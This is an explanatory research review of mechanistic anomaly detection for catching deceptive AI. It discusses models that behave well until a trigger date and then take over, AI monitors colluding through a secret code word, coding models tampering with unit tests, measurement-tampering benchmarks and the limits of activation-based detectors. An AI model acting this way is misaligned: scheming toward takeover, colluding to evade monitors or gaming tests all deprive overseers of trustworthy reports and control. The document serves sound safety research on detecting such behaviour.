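Filan put a case to Xu that looks harder. Before every decision, an AI goes through the same plan, which is to behave well until day 50 and then take over the world. On day 3, it checks the date and behaves well. Filan was not sure that the takeover would be an anomaly, because the AI has followed this plan all along.

In Xu's version, training runs only to day 40 and deployment to day 60. He asks for an argument that would make it obvious why the AI never harmed anyone in training. Someone who inspects the AI will find that it checks whether the date is earlier than day 50, and will ask why this check never led to disaster. It never did because training ended before day 50, so the check always passed. "This check always passes" is therefore a step in the explanation of the AI's good behaviour. On day 50 that step becomes false and the explanation no longer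 applies, so the detector can raise an alarm without any information about what the AI does when the check fails.

Christiano's test would give the same result if the explanation kept the two branches of the plan separate. The branch for day 50 and later contributed nothing to the trusted behaviour, so a sub-explanation can leave it out and still explain that behaviour equally well, but it explains none of the behaviour on day 50.

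The drawback is that the detector can also flag harmless changes in something that had been constant, as when a model first encounters a new year. Filan added the example of Sydney, the chatbot in Microsoft's Bing search engine, whose users argued with it about whether the year was 2023. He thought such a change could affect much of what a model does.

How many alarms this causes depends on whether the detector flags every constant that changes or only those that the explanation needs. If a model calculates ages by subtracting a birth year from the current year, an explanation of the subtraction can cover any year, so it does not need the step "the year is always 2023". But an explanation of the day-50 model's good behaviour does need the step about the date. Xu leaned towards flagging every constant that changes, which is safer but causes more false alarms.

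Developers could also vary the date in training. This would prevent some false alarms, and if the false dates were convincing, the day-50 model would reveal itself. But developers can only vary the conditions they think of and can fake. Jenner imagines AIs that monitor other AIs and secretly want to carry out a coup together. The developers train the monitors to report fake coups. This training fails if the AIs share a code word, "something only an AI would know", that lets a monitor recognize a real coup. The monitor then reports that all is well partly because of the code word, which never affected its reports on the trusted set. Jenner hopes that a detector could flag this even if the developers didn't know the code word existed.

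### One reason for everything

The main objection is that such a model may always act for one reason, its own advantage, so its betrayal would have the same reason as its earlier good behaviour. Filan raises one form of this objection with the worry that a description broad enough to cover chess might also cover waiting to take over.

Oliver Daniels-Koch objects that if aligned and misaligned models behave identically on the trusted set, a model could act there for misaligned reasons and later attempt a takeover for the same reasons. The method therefore seemed to him to assume that the model was aligned to begin with. Matolcsi argues that a narrow definition of "the usual reason" will cause false alarms in new situations, while a broad one will miss a takeover, because a scheming model has always done whatever helps it gain power. He never understood why ARC believed there had to be a workable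 definition between the two.

*Deep deceptiveness* gives a related reason for doubt. It argues that an AI deceives people because of a fact about the world, not because of a simple property of its thoughts. If deceiving people would serve the AI's ends, ordinary competent reasoning could lead it to do so, and there might be no separate "deception" mechanism to find.

A small calculation makes the difficulty concrete. Suppose a successful takeover is worth 1 to the model, a failed one costs it 4, and good behaviour is worth 0. If the model believes that a takeover would succeed with probability p, it will attempt one when

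p − 4(1 − p) > 0, which means p > 0.8.

In training, p never exceeds 0.3, and the model always behaves well. Later p reaches 0.9, the expected value of a takeover becomes 0.5, and the model attempts one, using the same formula it used in training. This looks uncomfortably like Xu's adder, which he does not want a detector to flag when the numbers get larger.

### Does the explanation have to mention the chance of success?

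Jenner acknowledges this objection but replies that not every "reason" is an adequate explanation. "The model is pursuing its own goals" does not explain why it gave a particular output. The explanation must also show why the model thought that output would serve its goals, and he hopes this would have to include its belief about whether it could take over. In training, the model behaved well because it believed a takeover would fail, but when it betrays people, it believes a takeover would succeed.

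This answers the broadest form of the objection well, since someone who knew only that the model wanted paperclips could not predict whether it would forecast a video honestly or lie. But mentioning the belief is not quite enough. The formula above, "The model attempts a takeover whenever p exceeds 0.8", also includes the belief, and it is true both before and after the turn.

The choice of behaviour to explain can help here. The formula fully explains how the model chooses its actions in every case, but explaining why the model's actions had always been harmless also requires the fact that p stayed below 0.8. That fact plays the same role as the check on the date, and it is false when the model defects. Similarly, explaining how the adder adds requires no limit on the size of the numbers, but explaining why its answers never exceeded 2,000 does.

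Xu describes two cases that a detector should distinguish. As a meteor heads for Earth, one AI does something unprecedented to deflect it, while another decides that people will be distracted and starts a rebellion. Filan did not know what notion of a mechanism would distinguish them. The table shows how three explanations apply to a model that has been waiting for a chance to defect.

| Explanation of its good behaviour in training | Does it still hold if the model rebels? | Does it still hold if the model deflects the meteor because a takeover would fail? |
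|---|---|---|
| The model does whatever serves its ends | Yes, so the detector misses the rebellion | Yes |
| Good behaviour serves its ends because it believes a takeover would fail | No, so the detector raises an alarm | Yes |
| It believes a takeover would fail, and no meteor is approaching | No, so the detector raises an alarm | No, so the detector raises a false alarm |

The middle explanation gives the right results. Jenner's reply gives a reason to reject the first explanation, but no rule for stopping before the third. We can choose the middle one because we already know that the chance of a successful takeover matters and the absence of a meteor does not. A detector that doesn't interpret the model would need another way to find this level of detail.

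Dividing the computation into smaller pieces does not automatically solve this. In an overview of its research, ARC warns against analysing a model one neuron at a time because no single neuron can be deceptively aligned. Deception, like other kinds of reasoning, depends on how the components interact. ARC therefore looks for pieces that are simple and also independent enough that they cannot work together towards a bad outcome. An explanation of the day-50 model has to connect the date check to the action it triggers.

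### Betrayal that has already begun

Even an explanation at the right level depends on a trusted set that contains no betrayals. Matolcsi doubts that people could collect one, because a deceptively aligned model may already have carried out small subversive acts unnoticed during training. A later attack would then have some precedent. He suspects that no set of examples can be both diverse enough to be useful and clean enough to exclude such behaviour.

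The effect on Christiano's test depends on how the explanation groups these acts. Suppose the model quietly exploits a gap in oversight in 1% of the trusted cases, and the builder, unaware of this, sets ε at 0.1%. If the explanation has a single mechanism for "exploit a gap in oversight when it is safe to do so", the test cannot leave it out, so a takeover that works through this mechanism will pass. If the explanation treats small acts and takeovers separately, the test can leave out the takeover and flag it, but the small acts will still pass as normal. Raising ε above 1% would let the test leave out the small acts too, along with every harmless mechanism that is equally rare. The builder cannot easily choose the right ε, because it depends on how often the model commits acts that people failed to see.

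A treacherous turn may also have no clear starting point. *EIS VIII An Engineer's Understanding of Deception* reports Charlie Steiner's observation that most backdoor research uses models that misbehave soon after the trigger appears, whereas a treacherous turn may be gradual, as when a model slowly acquires power. If people keep adding apparently harmless mechanisms to the approved list, each step of a gradual turn may differ only slightly from a mechanism they have already accepted.

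Jenner acknowledges the more basic worry that the "trusted" examples may come from a model that is already scheming, even if it has done nothing harmful so far. In that case, the anomaly occurs only when the model acts. He calls this scary, and would rely on such a detector as the sole defence only if he had great confidence in the method.

### Why false alarms cost less here

Christiano thinks that flagging every new situation may be acceptable for deceptive alignment, but not for ELK. In the vault, the owner may lose the diamond because of a false alarm about a new kind of wall. With a model that might defect, the immediate aim is to stop it from acting unsupervised at the wrong moment, and a false alarm leads to a delay and a more careful check.

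Suppose a model handles 100,000 cases a day and the detector wrongly flags one in 1,000. People would have to review about 100 harmless cases a day, which could be worthwhile if it meant catching one attempted takeover. This works only if reviewers have the time and ability to judge the flagged cases. It also fails if the detector flags everything, as a crude one might when the year changes. If the model defected on that same date, the defection would be hidden among thousands of false alarms. If people responded by approving everything that depends on the new date, they could approve the defection as well.

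Daniels-Koch later decided that his objection was framed in a somewhat confused way. He now thinks it makes more sense to start with a detector that catches all abnormal reasons, including deceptive alignment, and then reduce false alarms, for instance by comparing the common causes of several measurements. That second step could let some betrayals through. The two-sensor condition accepts any new way of keeping the diamond safe, so it could pass a plan in which the model protects the diamond and seizes power elsewhere. A builder who is mainly worried about betrayal may do better to skip that step and accept the false alarms.

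Xu thought that a detector limited to the original distribution might handle deceptive alignment, or possibly only some cases of it. The ARC overview calls a working version of mechanistic anomaly detection a cure for deceptive alignment, but its author cannot begin to describe how such a version would work and does not think anyone else at ARC can. ARC's main plan is now to estimate from a model's internal structure how often it would cause a catastrophe, and to train it until the estimate is acceptably low. This avoids deciding whether a betrayal happens for a new reason, but requires a definition of catastrophe and a description of the model's future inputs that includes the opportunities to defect it may be waiting for.

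## Choosing a test with a known right answer

Researchers have to test detectors on substitute cases in which somebody knows which mechanism produced each output, because they have no model known to be waiting for its chance to take over and no AI known to have defeated every camera in a building.

### What makes a test fair

A fair test needs four things:

- Two mechanisms produce the same visible output, so that the output alone does not give the answer away.
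- The experimenter knows which mechanism was at work in each case and can score the detector.
- The detector's builder does not use that knowledge in training.
- No shortcut separates the cases without examining mechanisms. The names Alice and Bob gave detectors such a shortcut in the early quirky datasets.

The scoring can also let in a shortcut. In the untrusted training programs for the vault built by Roger and colleagues, 40% keep the diamond and have three positive measurements, while 10% lose it and still have three positive measurements. In the other 50%, at least one measurement is negative, which nearly always means that the diamond is gone. Suppose a detector just repeats whether all the measurements are positive, and the experimenter asks how well it separates safe diamonds from missing ones. It ranks 50 of every 60 missing diamonds correctly and ties on the other 10, so its AUROC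 is about

(50 + ½ × 10) / 60 ≈ 0.92.

Yet this detector cannot recognise any successful tampering. Roger and colleagues therefore score detectors only on cases where every measurement is positive, and on those cases this detector scores 0.5.

A detector's low score is hard to interpret without knowing whether a better score was possible. Roger and colleagues also train a probe with the correct labels and use its score as a ceiling. If this probe does badly too, the model may not represent the truth in a form that a simple probe can read, and the low score is only weak evidence against the detector.

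Even a test that meets all these conditions may be a poor guide to realistic cases. Erik Jenner takes seriously the worry that this might be true of every test with a known answer, and that it might be hard to find out. A test has to use cases that people can label, but real tampering is worrying because people cannot label it.

### Backdoors

In the Alignment Research Center post, Christiano proposes backdoor detection as a game between an attacker and a defender. The attacker trains a model to do a task on clean data and to output large numbers when the input contains a trigger. The backdoor may hardly affect behaviour on clean data. Christiano assumes that more variable outputs make the model worse at its task, which presumably stops the attacker from hiding large outputs among equally large normal ones. The defender knows the clean data, sees a new input with a large output, and must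 decide whether the backdoor caused that output.

The game is much harder if the defender must commit to a method before the attacker chooses how to insert the backdoor. If the defender could still win reliably, Christiano would count that as meaningful evidence that people can distinguish mechanisms inside a model.

The defender has the large advantage of seeing the attack. Participants in the Trojan Detection Challenge, a contest on a related problem, do not see the attack. They receive a model and must determine whether it has a backdoor or construct an input that triggers the backdoor. Christiano expects recognising an attack to be "radically easier". If a trigger can be any sequence of five words from a vocabulary of 50,000, there are about 3 × 10²³ candidates, whereas the defender in Christiano's game has to judge a single input. Jenner thinks the easier task is arguably sufficient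 for safety, because a detector that runs alongside a model also receives each input as it arrives.

Backdoors are convenient tests because researchers can plant them in tiny models and know exactly which inputs contain the trigger. The quirky language models and the image classifiers with a checkerboard trigger are both tests of this kind.

A backdoor resembles a treacherous turn because both are very rare in training and even one failure in use may be unacceptable. But researchers train the backdoored behaviour into the model, whereas a scheming model would misbehave without any such training. Jenner suggests that adversarial examples, which are inputs optimised to fool a model, may be a better proxy in this respect. Christiano thinks any workable method ought to catch backdoors, so missing them should count heavily against a detector. Catching them is weaker evidence in its favour, since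 a planted behaviour may be easier to separate from the rest of the network than one that grew out of ordinary planning.

### Natural pairs

Christiano's second kind of test uses models as they are. The experimenter picks something that a language model does for two different reasons, builds a trusted set from one of them, and checks whether the detector notices the other. Three of his examples are:

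| What the model writes | Reason in the trusted set | New reason |
|---|---|---|
| A character in a story answers a factual question wrongly | The model does not know the answer | The model thinks the character does not know, or would lie |
| "Yes", when asked whether at least one of two statements is true | The model thinks the first is true | The model thinks the second is true |
| One event happened at 12:03 pm and another at 12:04 pm | The model thinks they were a minute apart | The model thinks the second was scheduled almost exactly 24 hours after the first |

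Labeling examples takes more work here than with backdoors. For the first pair, the experimenter could ask the model the same question outside the story. If the model answers correctly there, the character's mistake is probably not due to the model's ignorance. But a story about a liar or a small child will often describe the character that way, and a detector could score well by picking up the description.

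The second pair is easier to control. The experimenter can choose statements that the model judges correctly when shown individually, then swap their order between the trusted and new cases, so that both sets cover the same topics. The pair also matches a goal Xu described to Filan. He would like a theory of explanations to identify which part of an "A or B" explanation applies to a particular input.

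The model may not use two mechanisms. It might check both statements with the same procedure, and then a detector that raises no alarm would be right, even though the experimenter marks it wrong. With a backdoor, the experimenter at least knows that the trigger changes what the model does.

A detector that passed many such tests would show that it can draw distinctions nobody planted. Jenner thinks this might make natural pairs a better proxy for realistic problems than backdoors, and he lists a benchmark of such pairs among the projects he would like to see. Christiano thinks researchers would learn a lot from building tools that could easily tell the two reasons apart, and that it would be easy to write a very long list of pairs.

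### Toy worlds

A small simulated world can resemble the vault more closely, and the experimenter can look up what really happened in it. Christiano describes three such worlds in the Alignment Research Center post.

The first is a grid with walls, a diamond and rocks of various colours and weights. The diamond starts on a pressure plate that measures the weight on it, and two cameras detect the colour of whatever is in front of them. A robot can push things around for 200 time steps, after which a robber wakes up and tries to push the diamond off the edge. A model learns to predict the sensor readings from the starting position and the robot's actions. The detector should distinguish plans that keep the diamond in place, perhaps by trapping the robber, from plans that put diamond-coloured objects in front of the cameras and something of the right weight on the plate.

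The second is the earlier Game of Life example, in which two well-timed gliders can imitate one. To make this a test of planning, Christiano lets an agent send in gliders from the edge of a 100-by-100 grid.

In the third, a program turns a string of 10,000 bits into a picture by drawing lines, circles and squares, and a trained network detects whether there is a square near the centre. It usually detects one because the program drew a square, but occasionally four separate lines happen to form one. The two pictures could be identical, and then nothing in the network would differ, so the anomaly detector has to monitor the drawing program as well.

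In the first two worlds, the model will probably have to predict extra information, such as the full state of the grid, to learn how its world works. An experimenter could read the answer from this information, so Christiano imagines that it comes in a form people cannot understand. The test is fair only if the detector's builder treats the information as unreadable.

He expects all three to be fairly easy cases of eliciting latent knowledge. Solving them by comparing mechanisms still seems non-trivial to him, and he thinks a solution of that kind would be fairly likely to work on harder cases too. This is a hope, since no such method exists yet, and the worlds are too small to show much about whether a method would work on a large network.

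### Redwood's tampering benchmark

Redwood Research's 2023 benchmark was an early attempt to test the vault problem on language models. Besides the vault programs, Roger and colleagues built three datasets from text and code:

| Dataset | Measurements | Hidden truth | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vault programs | Greatest shine, greatest hardness, the word "Diamond" | Is the diamond still there? | Four methods beat the simple baselines |
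| Stories about an AI with a profit target | What an auditor would find on the bank's website, by calling the bank and in the transactions | Does the account really hold the money? | One method is clearly best, but far from perfect |
| Instructions for editing a text | Does the edited text contain positive emotions, predictions and a reference to a film? | Was the condition that calls for all three met? | Two methods beat the simple baselines, but neither comes close to the ceiling |
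| Short computer functions | Which test cases pass? | Is the function correct? | No method beats the simple baselines |

The last dataset shows how easily a measurement can be wrong. For example, if a function should add two numbers but instead doubles the first, it still passes the tests 1 + 1 = 2 and 2 + 2 = 4.

OpenAI's language model GPT-4 wrote the stories and supplied the auditor's findings and the truth. The trusted stories are simply written and cover fewer situations. In the untrusted stories, the AI often makes money without tampering with the account, but by methods that sound like tampering, such as hacking and forgery. A detector that reacted to any mention of crime would therefore raise many false alarms.

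In each case, Roger and colleagues first trained a model to predict the measurements, then tried to turn it into a detector without using the truth on untrusted examples. Three of the methods train a probe on the model's activations:

- **Evidence of tampering.** The probe learns to distinguish trusted examples from untrusted ones whose measurements contradict each other. The hope is that it will also recognise tampering that succeeded completely.
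- **Dirtiness.** The probe learns to distinguish trusted from untrusted examples among those with all measurements positive. The hope is that fakes look less like the trusted set than honest successes do.
- **Concept erasure.** The experimenter removes the direction in the activations that encodes "all measurements are positive", then trains a probe on trusted examples, in the hope that it will have to rely on the truth instead.

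### Exclusion finetuning

The fourth method changes the model itself. Finetuning means further training of a model that has already learned something. The model keeps learning to predict each separate measurement on all the data. It also keeps learning to predict whether all of them are positive, but not on the untrusted examples where they are. (One sentence in the paper has the method leaving out the negative examples, but the appendix makes clear that it leaves out the positive ones.)

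To see why this might help, let d mean that the diamond is there, and let t₁, t₂ and t₃ mean that somebody has doctored the first, second or third measurement. A measurement is positive if the diamond is there or somebody has doctored it, so all three are positive when

d or (t₁ and t₂ and t₃).

The second part matters only when all three measurements have been tampered with, and finetuning leaves those examples out, so it doesn't reinforce the link from tampering to the model's joint prediction. If that link disappears, the joint prediction will depend only on d, which is what the owner wants to know.

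But a network could compute the same thing in another way:

(d or t₁) and (d or t₂) and (d or t₃).

Here the model predicts each measurement and then checks that all three are positive. It needs every part of this calculation for the remaining examples, so finetuning doesn't weaken any of it, and the model still accepts the fakes. Both rules fit the finetuning data perfectly. In *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement*, Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues (2025) describe the general problem that when a shortcut agrees with the right answer on every labelled example, the data do not determine which of the two a model should learn. They propose learning a set of concepts instead of relying on training to find the right one.

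On the vault programs, exclusion finetuning reached an AUROC of 0.89. When Roger and colleagues dropped the training on separate measurements and kept only the restricted training on the joint prediction, the simpler version scored 0.90. They concluded that their reasoning about the two rules probably did not explain why the method worked. A detector can therefore score well on a test with known answers even when researchers don't know why it works, which matters to anyone who wants to use it where the answers are unknown.

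### What the tampering scores mean

The probe for evidence of tampering did best on the vault programs, scoring 0.93, and the dirtiness probe scored 0.91. Even the tampering probe ranked a fake above a real diamond in about 7 of every 100 pairs. The paper is inconsistent about whether any method comes close to the ceiling, which is the probe trained on correct labels. According to its results section, none does, but according to a summary table, four do.

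Both probes did about as well on kinds of action that Roger and colleagues had held out of training, which is encouraging for detecting new forms of tampering. Less encouragingly, the results hardly changed when the researchers replaced Python's keywords and symbols with arbitrary letters. They took this as a hint that the models were mostly finding patterns in the data and making little use of what they had previously learned about code. The vault programs come from templates, so such patterns may not exist elsewhere.

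The probe for evidence of tampering also uses information that Christiano's basic detector does not. Contradictory measurements are examples of tampering that partly failed, so the probe has to generalise from failed to successful tampering, rather than from honest cases alone. This helps in the vault and the stories, where contradictions are strong evidence of interference. It helps less with functions, since a function that passes three tests out of five is usually just wrong. The function and text datasets contain no strong evidence of failed tampering, and Roger and colleagues could not tell whether their methods did badly there because of a real weakness or because the datasets were unrealistic. The model also did poorly on the functions, predicting individual test results with an AUROC of only 0.77.

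Redwood's researchers see this extra structure as a reason for optimism. Their follow-up post, *Measurement tampering detection as a special case of weak-to-strong generalization*, describes tampering detection as one version of a wider problem, in which a strong model learns from a weak model's labels. They think tampering detection is more likely to work than a solution to the whole problem, though the latter would be more valuable.

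All four datasets are fixed. No AI learned to tamper in order to earn a reward, and none tried to evade a detector.

### Cheating as a natural case

Experimenters could get examples of tampering from a coding model instead of writing them. Roger and colleagues give the example of a model rewarded for passing unit tests, which are automatic checks of its code. The model may sometimes interfere with the tests so that they pass, instead of doing the task.

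This case suits a detector because the model can get the same visible result, a pass, by doing the task or by exploiting the scoring. The trusted set could be tasks where people have ruled out any exploit. To label solutions, experimenters could keep a second set of tests hidden from the model and look for solutions that pass the visible tests but fail the hidden ones. An honest mistake can also produce that pattern, so someone would still have to read the doubtful cases.

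A detector could take a shortcut by relying on the model's written record of its work. If a model openly rewrites the test file, anyone who reads the record can catch it, so a detector that also catches it has not shown that it can distinguish mechanisms. A harder test would keep only the cases of cheating that a reader of the record misses but the hidden tests expose. Success on those cases would be stronger evidence than success on the vault programs, because the cheating arises from the model's own attempts to pass.

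### When crude methods win

Xu told Filan that strong baselines already exist for practical versions of the task, but that they do not work in the way he wants. Retraining or finetuning the model can often solve a test, as can other techniques that intuitively would not work in more complicated settings. This makes it hard to tell whether a more principled method is making progress. If a baseline and a principled method both score 0.98, the test cannot show which would still work on a harder problem.

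Each kind of test has its own crude solutions:

| Crude method | Where it can succeed | Why that may not carry over |
|---|---|---|
| Finetune the model on trusted data | Backdoors | For a model that may be scheming, the trusted data is just its normal training data |
| Train a classifier to tell the cases apart | Toy worlds | There is little reason to expect a human simulator to be easier to learn there, as it may be in harder cases |
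| Ask a capable language model for the truth | Some of Redwood's datasets | When a model knows more than people do, it may answer with what people would believe |

Roger and colleagues knew about the last of these. They used smaller models that they had trained to predict measurements, which made the test more artificial, but they thought this setup more closely resembled the hard cases.

Jenner sees strong baselines partly as an advantage because they give interpretability researchers a clear target. He suspects that these baselines are well ahead of current interpretability methods. A tool meant to reveal a network's mechanisms should beat a method that ignores them, and researchers can test whether it does without having to judge how well people understand the network.

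He suggests using many tests that each isolate a different difficulty, and looking for methods that do well on all of them, so that crude methods are less likely to succeed. Researchers can also attack the detector by searching for inputs that evade it or by finetuning the model to evade it. An even harder test would use the detector's outputs to train an AI not to tamper, then check whether the AI had stopped tampering or had only learned to avoid being flagged.

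## Detectors that read a model's activations

The easiest detectors to build do not need an explanation of the model's behaviour. In the baseline described earlier, for example, the builder records activations on the trusted set and fits a distribution to them, and the detector flags any new input whose activations lie too far from that distribution. This also takes little extra compute, since the model computes the activations anyway.

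### Measuring the distance

Ordinary distance is a poor measure of how far a new input lies from the trusted ones. Some activations vary a great deal when nothing is wrong, and many of them rise and fall together. The Mahalanobis distance allows for both:

D(x) = √((x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)).

Here x is the list of activations on the new input and μ is their average on the trusted set. Σ is the covariance matrix, a table of how much each activation varies and how much each pair varies together. Its inverse, Σ⁻¹, gives most weight to differences in directions where the trusted activations vary least.

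Suppose a layer has only two activations. On the trusted set, both have an average of 0 and a variance of 1, and their correlation is 0.9, so they are usually high or low together. For a new input with activations (a, b), the formula becomes

D² = (a² + b² − 1.8ab) / 0.19.

| New activations | Ordinary distance from (0, 0) | D² | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 2) | 2.83 | 0.8 / 0.19 = 4.21 | 2.05 |
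| (1, −1) | 1.41 | 3.8 / 0.19 = 20 | 4.47 |

The point (1, −1) is nearer to the average, but its score is more than twice as high because it breaks the usual pattern. Neither value is unusual on its own, so the widget factory's rule, which checks each measurement separately, would pass it.

A layer of a real language model has thousands of activations. If there are fewer trusted examples than activations, Σ has no inverse and the formula does not work. Johnston and colleagues had this problem with a related score and kept only the directions in which the trusted activations varied. The score then ignores every other direction, even though something new could well appear in one of them.

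The Mahalanobis distance also assumes that the trusted activations form a single cluster around their average. If they form two clusters, one near −5 and one near 5, a new value of 0 equals the average and gets a distance of 0, even though no trusted example is near it. The local outlier factor avoids this problem by comparing the density of trusted examples around the new point with the density around its nearest neighbours.

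### What else to record

Raw activations contain a lot of information unrelated to the answer, such as the subject and wording of the prompt, so researchers have tried several replacements.

A detector can use the outputs of probes instead of raw activations. The builder trains a probe at each layer to predict the answer on trusted examples, then records each probe's confidence on a new input. This gives one number per layer instead of thousands, so the average and covariance are much easier to estimate. It should also reduce false alarms on inputs that differ only in subject, but the detector misses anything the probes do not pick up.

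Another detector uses reconstruction error as its score. An autoencoder is a network that learns to compress activations into a shorter description and then rebuild them. If it is trained only on trusted activations, it should rebuild similar ones accurately and unfamiliar ones badly. An autoencoder can learn curved patterns that an average and a covariance cannot describe. However, a large error shows that the description left something out, which may not matter to the model's output.

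A sparse autoencoder describes activations using a few features from a large collection. The builder can count the features that are active on the new input but were never active on the trusted set. This would work well if a new mechanism always activated new features.

Attribution comes closest to asking how the model reached its answer. It estimates how much the answer would change if one component of the network produced a different output. Let S be the model's preference for "Yes" over "No", o the component's output on the new input, and o′ its average output. Attribution patching estimates the effect of replacing o with o′ as

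change in S ≈ (o′ − o) · ∂S/∂o,

where ∂S/∂o measures how sensitive S is to a small change in o. A component may be unusually active without affecting the answer, in which case its attribution is close to 0. The advantage is that one calculation covers all the components, but *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* warns that this is only a first-order approximation. If S is the square of o, for example, replacing 1 with −1 leaves S unchanged, but the formula predicts a change of −4.

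### The first quirky models

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, tested the version based on probe outputs. They finetuned eight language models, with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, separately on each of 12 sets of two-choice questions, producing 96 quirky models. As in the later experiment, each model was meant to answer correctly for Alice and follow a fixed faulty rule for Bob.

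In the addition task, Bob's rule adds one to the first digit of the true sum. For 23 + 41, he accepts 74 and rejects 64. When asked whether a city is in the Northern Hemisphere, Bob answers yes if it lies east of the Greenwich meridian. He is wrong about Sydney and New York but right about Tokyo, which is both north and east. Alice also answers yes for Tokyo, but for a different reason.

Mallen and colleagues fitted the detector to Alice's easy questions, then tested how well the Mahalanobis distance separated Bob's hard questions from Alice's hard ones. The AUROC averaged between 0.90 and 0.95, depending on the type of probe, and was close to 1 on most tasks. The detector did worse on science questions, and on naming a region's capital and matching books to authors, two tasks where finetuning had produced little difference between Alice and Bob. Results varied little between models.

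The study's other main finding was that the activations still carried much of the correct answer while the model was giving Bob's, which may explain why this worked. A probe trained only on Alice's easy questions picked out the correct answer to Bob's hard ones with an AUROC of up to 0.79, compared with 0.53 for probes that reproduced Bob's answers and a ceiling of 0.87. The middle layers carried the correct answer most reliably, while later layers sometimes followed the output. Probes at different depths would therefore agree in Alice's case and disagree in Bob's, much like the two activations at (1, −1).

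This explanation applies only to a model that represents the truth and then departs from it. Mallen and colleagues acknowledge that a model might instead use the same mechanism for every answer, one that does not track the truth but gives wrong answers only on questions nobody can check. The detector would then have no difference in mechanism to find.

### More names and more detectors

The 2023 detector could use the names "Alice" and "Bob" as a shortcut, so the next experiments used groups of names. EleutherAI, the research group behind this work, thought a good probe should ignore the particular name in the prompt, but the detector based on probe outputs did significantly worse with the new names.

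EleutherAI then compared many combinations of features and scores on one model, Mistral 7B. It dropped the capitals and authors tasks, where the model began to overfit before it learned to answer differently for Bob. Among detectors that used only trusted data, the Mahalanobis distance on raw activations had the highest average AUROC, 0.87. Johnston and colleagues later reported 0.82 for the same feature, score and model, so small differences between methods probably mean little.

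Detectors that could also use the unlabelled test questions did better. The best reached 0.94 with a score called quantum entropy, which gives extra weight to the direction in which the new inputs vary more than the trusted ones. If many of the new inputs are anomalous in the same way, they increase the variation in one direction, which makes them easier to find. Bob's single rule suits this method well. EleutherAI points out that the advantage may disappear if a system has more kinds of anomaly than there are examples. The method also wouldn't help detect the first theft from the vault.

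The Mahalanobis distance on activations scored at least 0.988 on seven of the ten tasks, but much worse on the other three: answering science questions, judging whether a review is positive, and judging whether one sentence implies or contradicts another. In the last of these, Bob's rule only checks for words such as "not". The distance scored 0.57 there, while a detector using attribution scored over 0.9. Attribution evidently captured something that the distance on raw activations missed, but simply combining the two did not raise the average score.

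The Mahalanobis distance adds up differences in every direction, so it can also give an honest answer a higher anomaly score merely because the question is hard. Plots of the population task, which asks whether a city has more than a certain number of inhabitants, show how this can happen. At a middle layer, the direction of greatest variation separated Alice's questions from Bob's, and the next direction separated Alice's easy questions from her hard ones.

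EleutherAI also took matching Alice and Bob prompts and estimated the effect of swapping activations between them along one connection at a time. A real detector could not use this check, because it requires known examples of Bob's behaviour. On several tasks, a single connection between two late layers seemed to play a large part in switching the model between the two kinds of answer, which suggests that the mechanism was fairly compact. The attribution features could not have revealed it, because they covered only attention heads, which move information between words, and this connection ran between components of another kind.

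In a smaller experiment, EleutherAI used the Mahalanobis distance to detect images altered to fool a classifier. The AUROC was around 0.8 for an ordinary classifier and no better than chance for one designed to resist such images. Attribution did slightly better than chance on the resistant classifier.

### A second model

EleutherAI had kept another model, Llama 3.1 8B, out of these comparisons to use as a fresh test. *MAD research update 2* reports that the detectors again did well on arithmetic but poorly on everything else. Johnston and colleagues give the full results for both models. The first two columns of scores below show the best detector that used only trusted data, and the last two show quantum entropy on activations.

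| Task | Mistral, best | Llama, best | Mistral, quantum entropy | Llama, quantum entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five kinds of arithmetic | 0.98–1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 (four kinds) | 1.00 |
| City population | 0.99 | 0.58 | 1.00 | 0.54 |
| Hemisphere | 0.95 | 0.58\* | 1.00 | 0.62\* |
| Implication or contradiction | 0.96 | 0.56\* | 0.81 | 0.57\* |
| Review sentiment | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.98 | 0.79 |
| Science questions | 0.64 | 0.57\* | 0.64 | 0.39\* |

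\* Llama did not learn to answer differently for Alice and Bob on these tasks.

The "best" columns overstate how well the detectors would do in practice, because they show the top detector for each task, chosen after the results were known. A builder without labelled anomalies would have to choose a detector in advance, and none worked across all models and tasks. For example, on Mistral's implication task, the same scoring rule gave 0.96 with attribution and 0.51 with raw activations.

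The starred results come from cases with little or no anomalous behaviour to detect, so they are not evidence against the detectors. (Johnston and colleagues include the implication task among these cases in one passage but not in another. EleutherAI's measurements confirm that it belongs there.) The starred results also lower the averages. Llama's average for quantum entropy is 0.79 over all ten tasks, but about 0.90 without the starred ones.

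The failure on the population task is harder to excuse because both models learned to answer differently for Bob. They used the same faulty rule, based on whether the city is in one of the ten most populous countries. Quantum entropy separated the two kinds of answer perfectly in Mistral but barely better than chance in Llama. Someone who had developed the detector on Mistral would have had good reason to trust it. EleutherAI concluded that its methods could fail to reliably detect anomalous behaviour of practical importance.

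On the science questions, the detector had an AUROC of 0.39, meaning it tended to rank Alice's honest answers as more anomalous than Bob's. The extreme change in labels described earlier probably caused this by making honest answers to hard questions look unlike anything in the trusted set.

### What the successful tasks had in common

Arithmetic was the clearest success, on both models. Beyond that, detectors tended to work where the model's behaviour differed strongly between Alice and Bob, although there were exceptions. A better guide was how far apart the two sets of activations were. Johnston and colleagues measured this at each layer as

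separation = (squared distance between the Alice average and the Bob average) / (total variance of the activations).

No detector did well when the separation was below 0.01, and few did badly when it was above 0.1. The science questions were again the main exception. Llama had less separation than Mistral, which largely explains its worse results.

The builder of a real detector cannot calculate this number, because it requires knowing which examples are Bob's. EleutherAI looked for a substitute that can be measured without labels, but how widely the model's outputs varied explained only about a fifth of the differences in separation. So a builder who gets no alarms has no good way to tell whether the model is behaving normally or the detector does not work on it.

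More elaborate detectors did not help much. Across tasks and layers, results for the Mahalanobis distance correlated at 0.97 with those for the local outlier factor and at 0.99 with those for a count of new features from a sparse autoencoder. Most methods that start from activations seem to draw the same distinctions. The Mahalanobis distance's correlation with an attribution-based detector was only 0.60. Attribution sometimes beat chance modestly at layers where activations did not, but it did worse overall. EleutherAI also transformed Llama's activations into a simpler distribution before measuring the distance, but the scores barely changed. It then lowered the work's priority until someone had a significantly new idea.

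### Active features and active mechanisms

Even when detectors succeed, it can be unclear what they detected. Johnston and colleagues report that Mistral did not learn to behave differently for Bob in modular addition, yet several detectors separated Alice's prompts from Bob's almost perfectly on that task. The model may have had some internal difference that hardly affected its answers. Or the detectors may have picked up which group of names was in the prompt, whether or not the model used a different method to answer.

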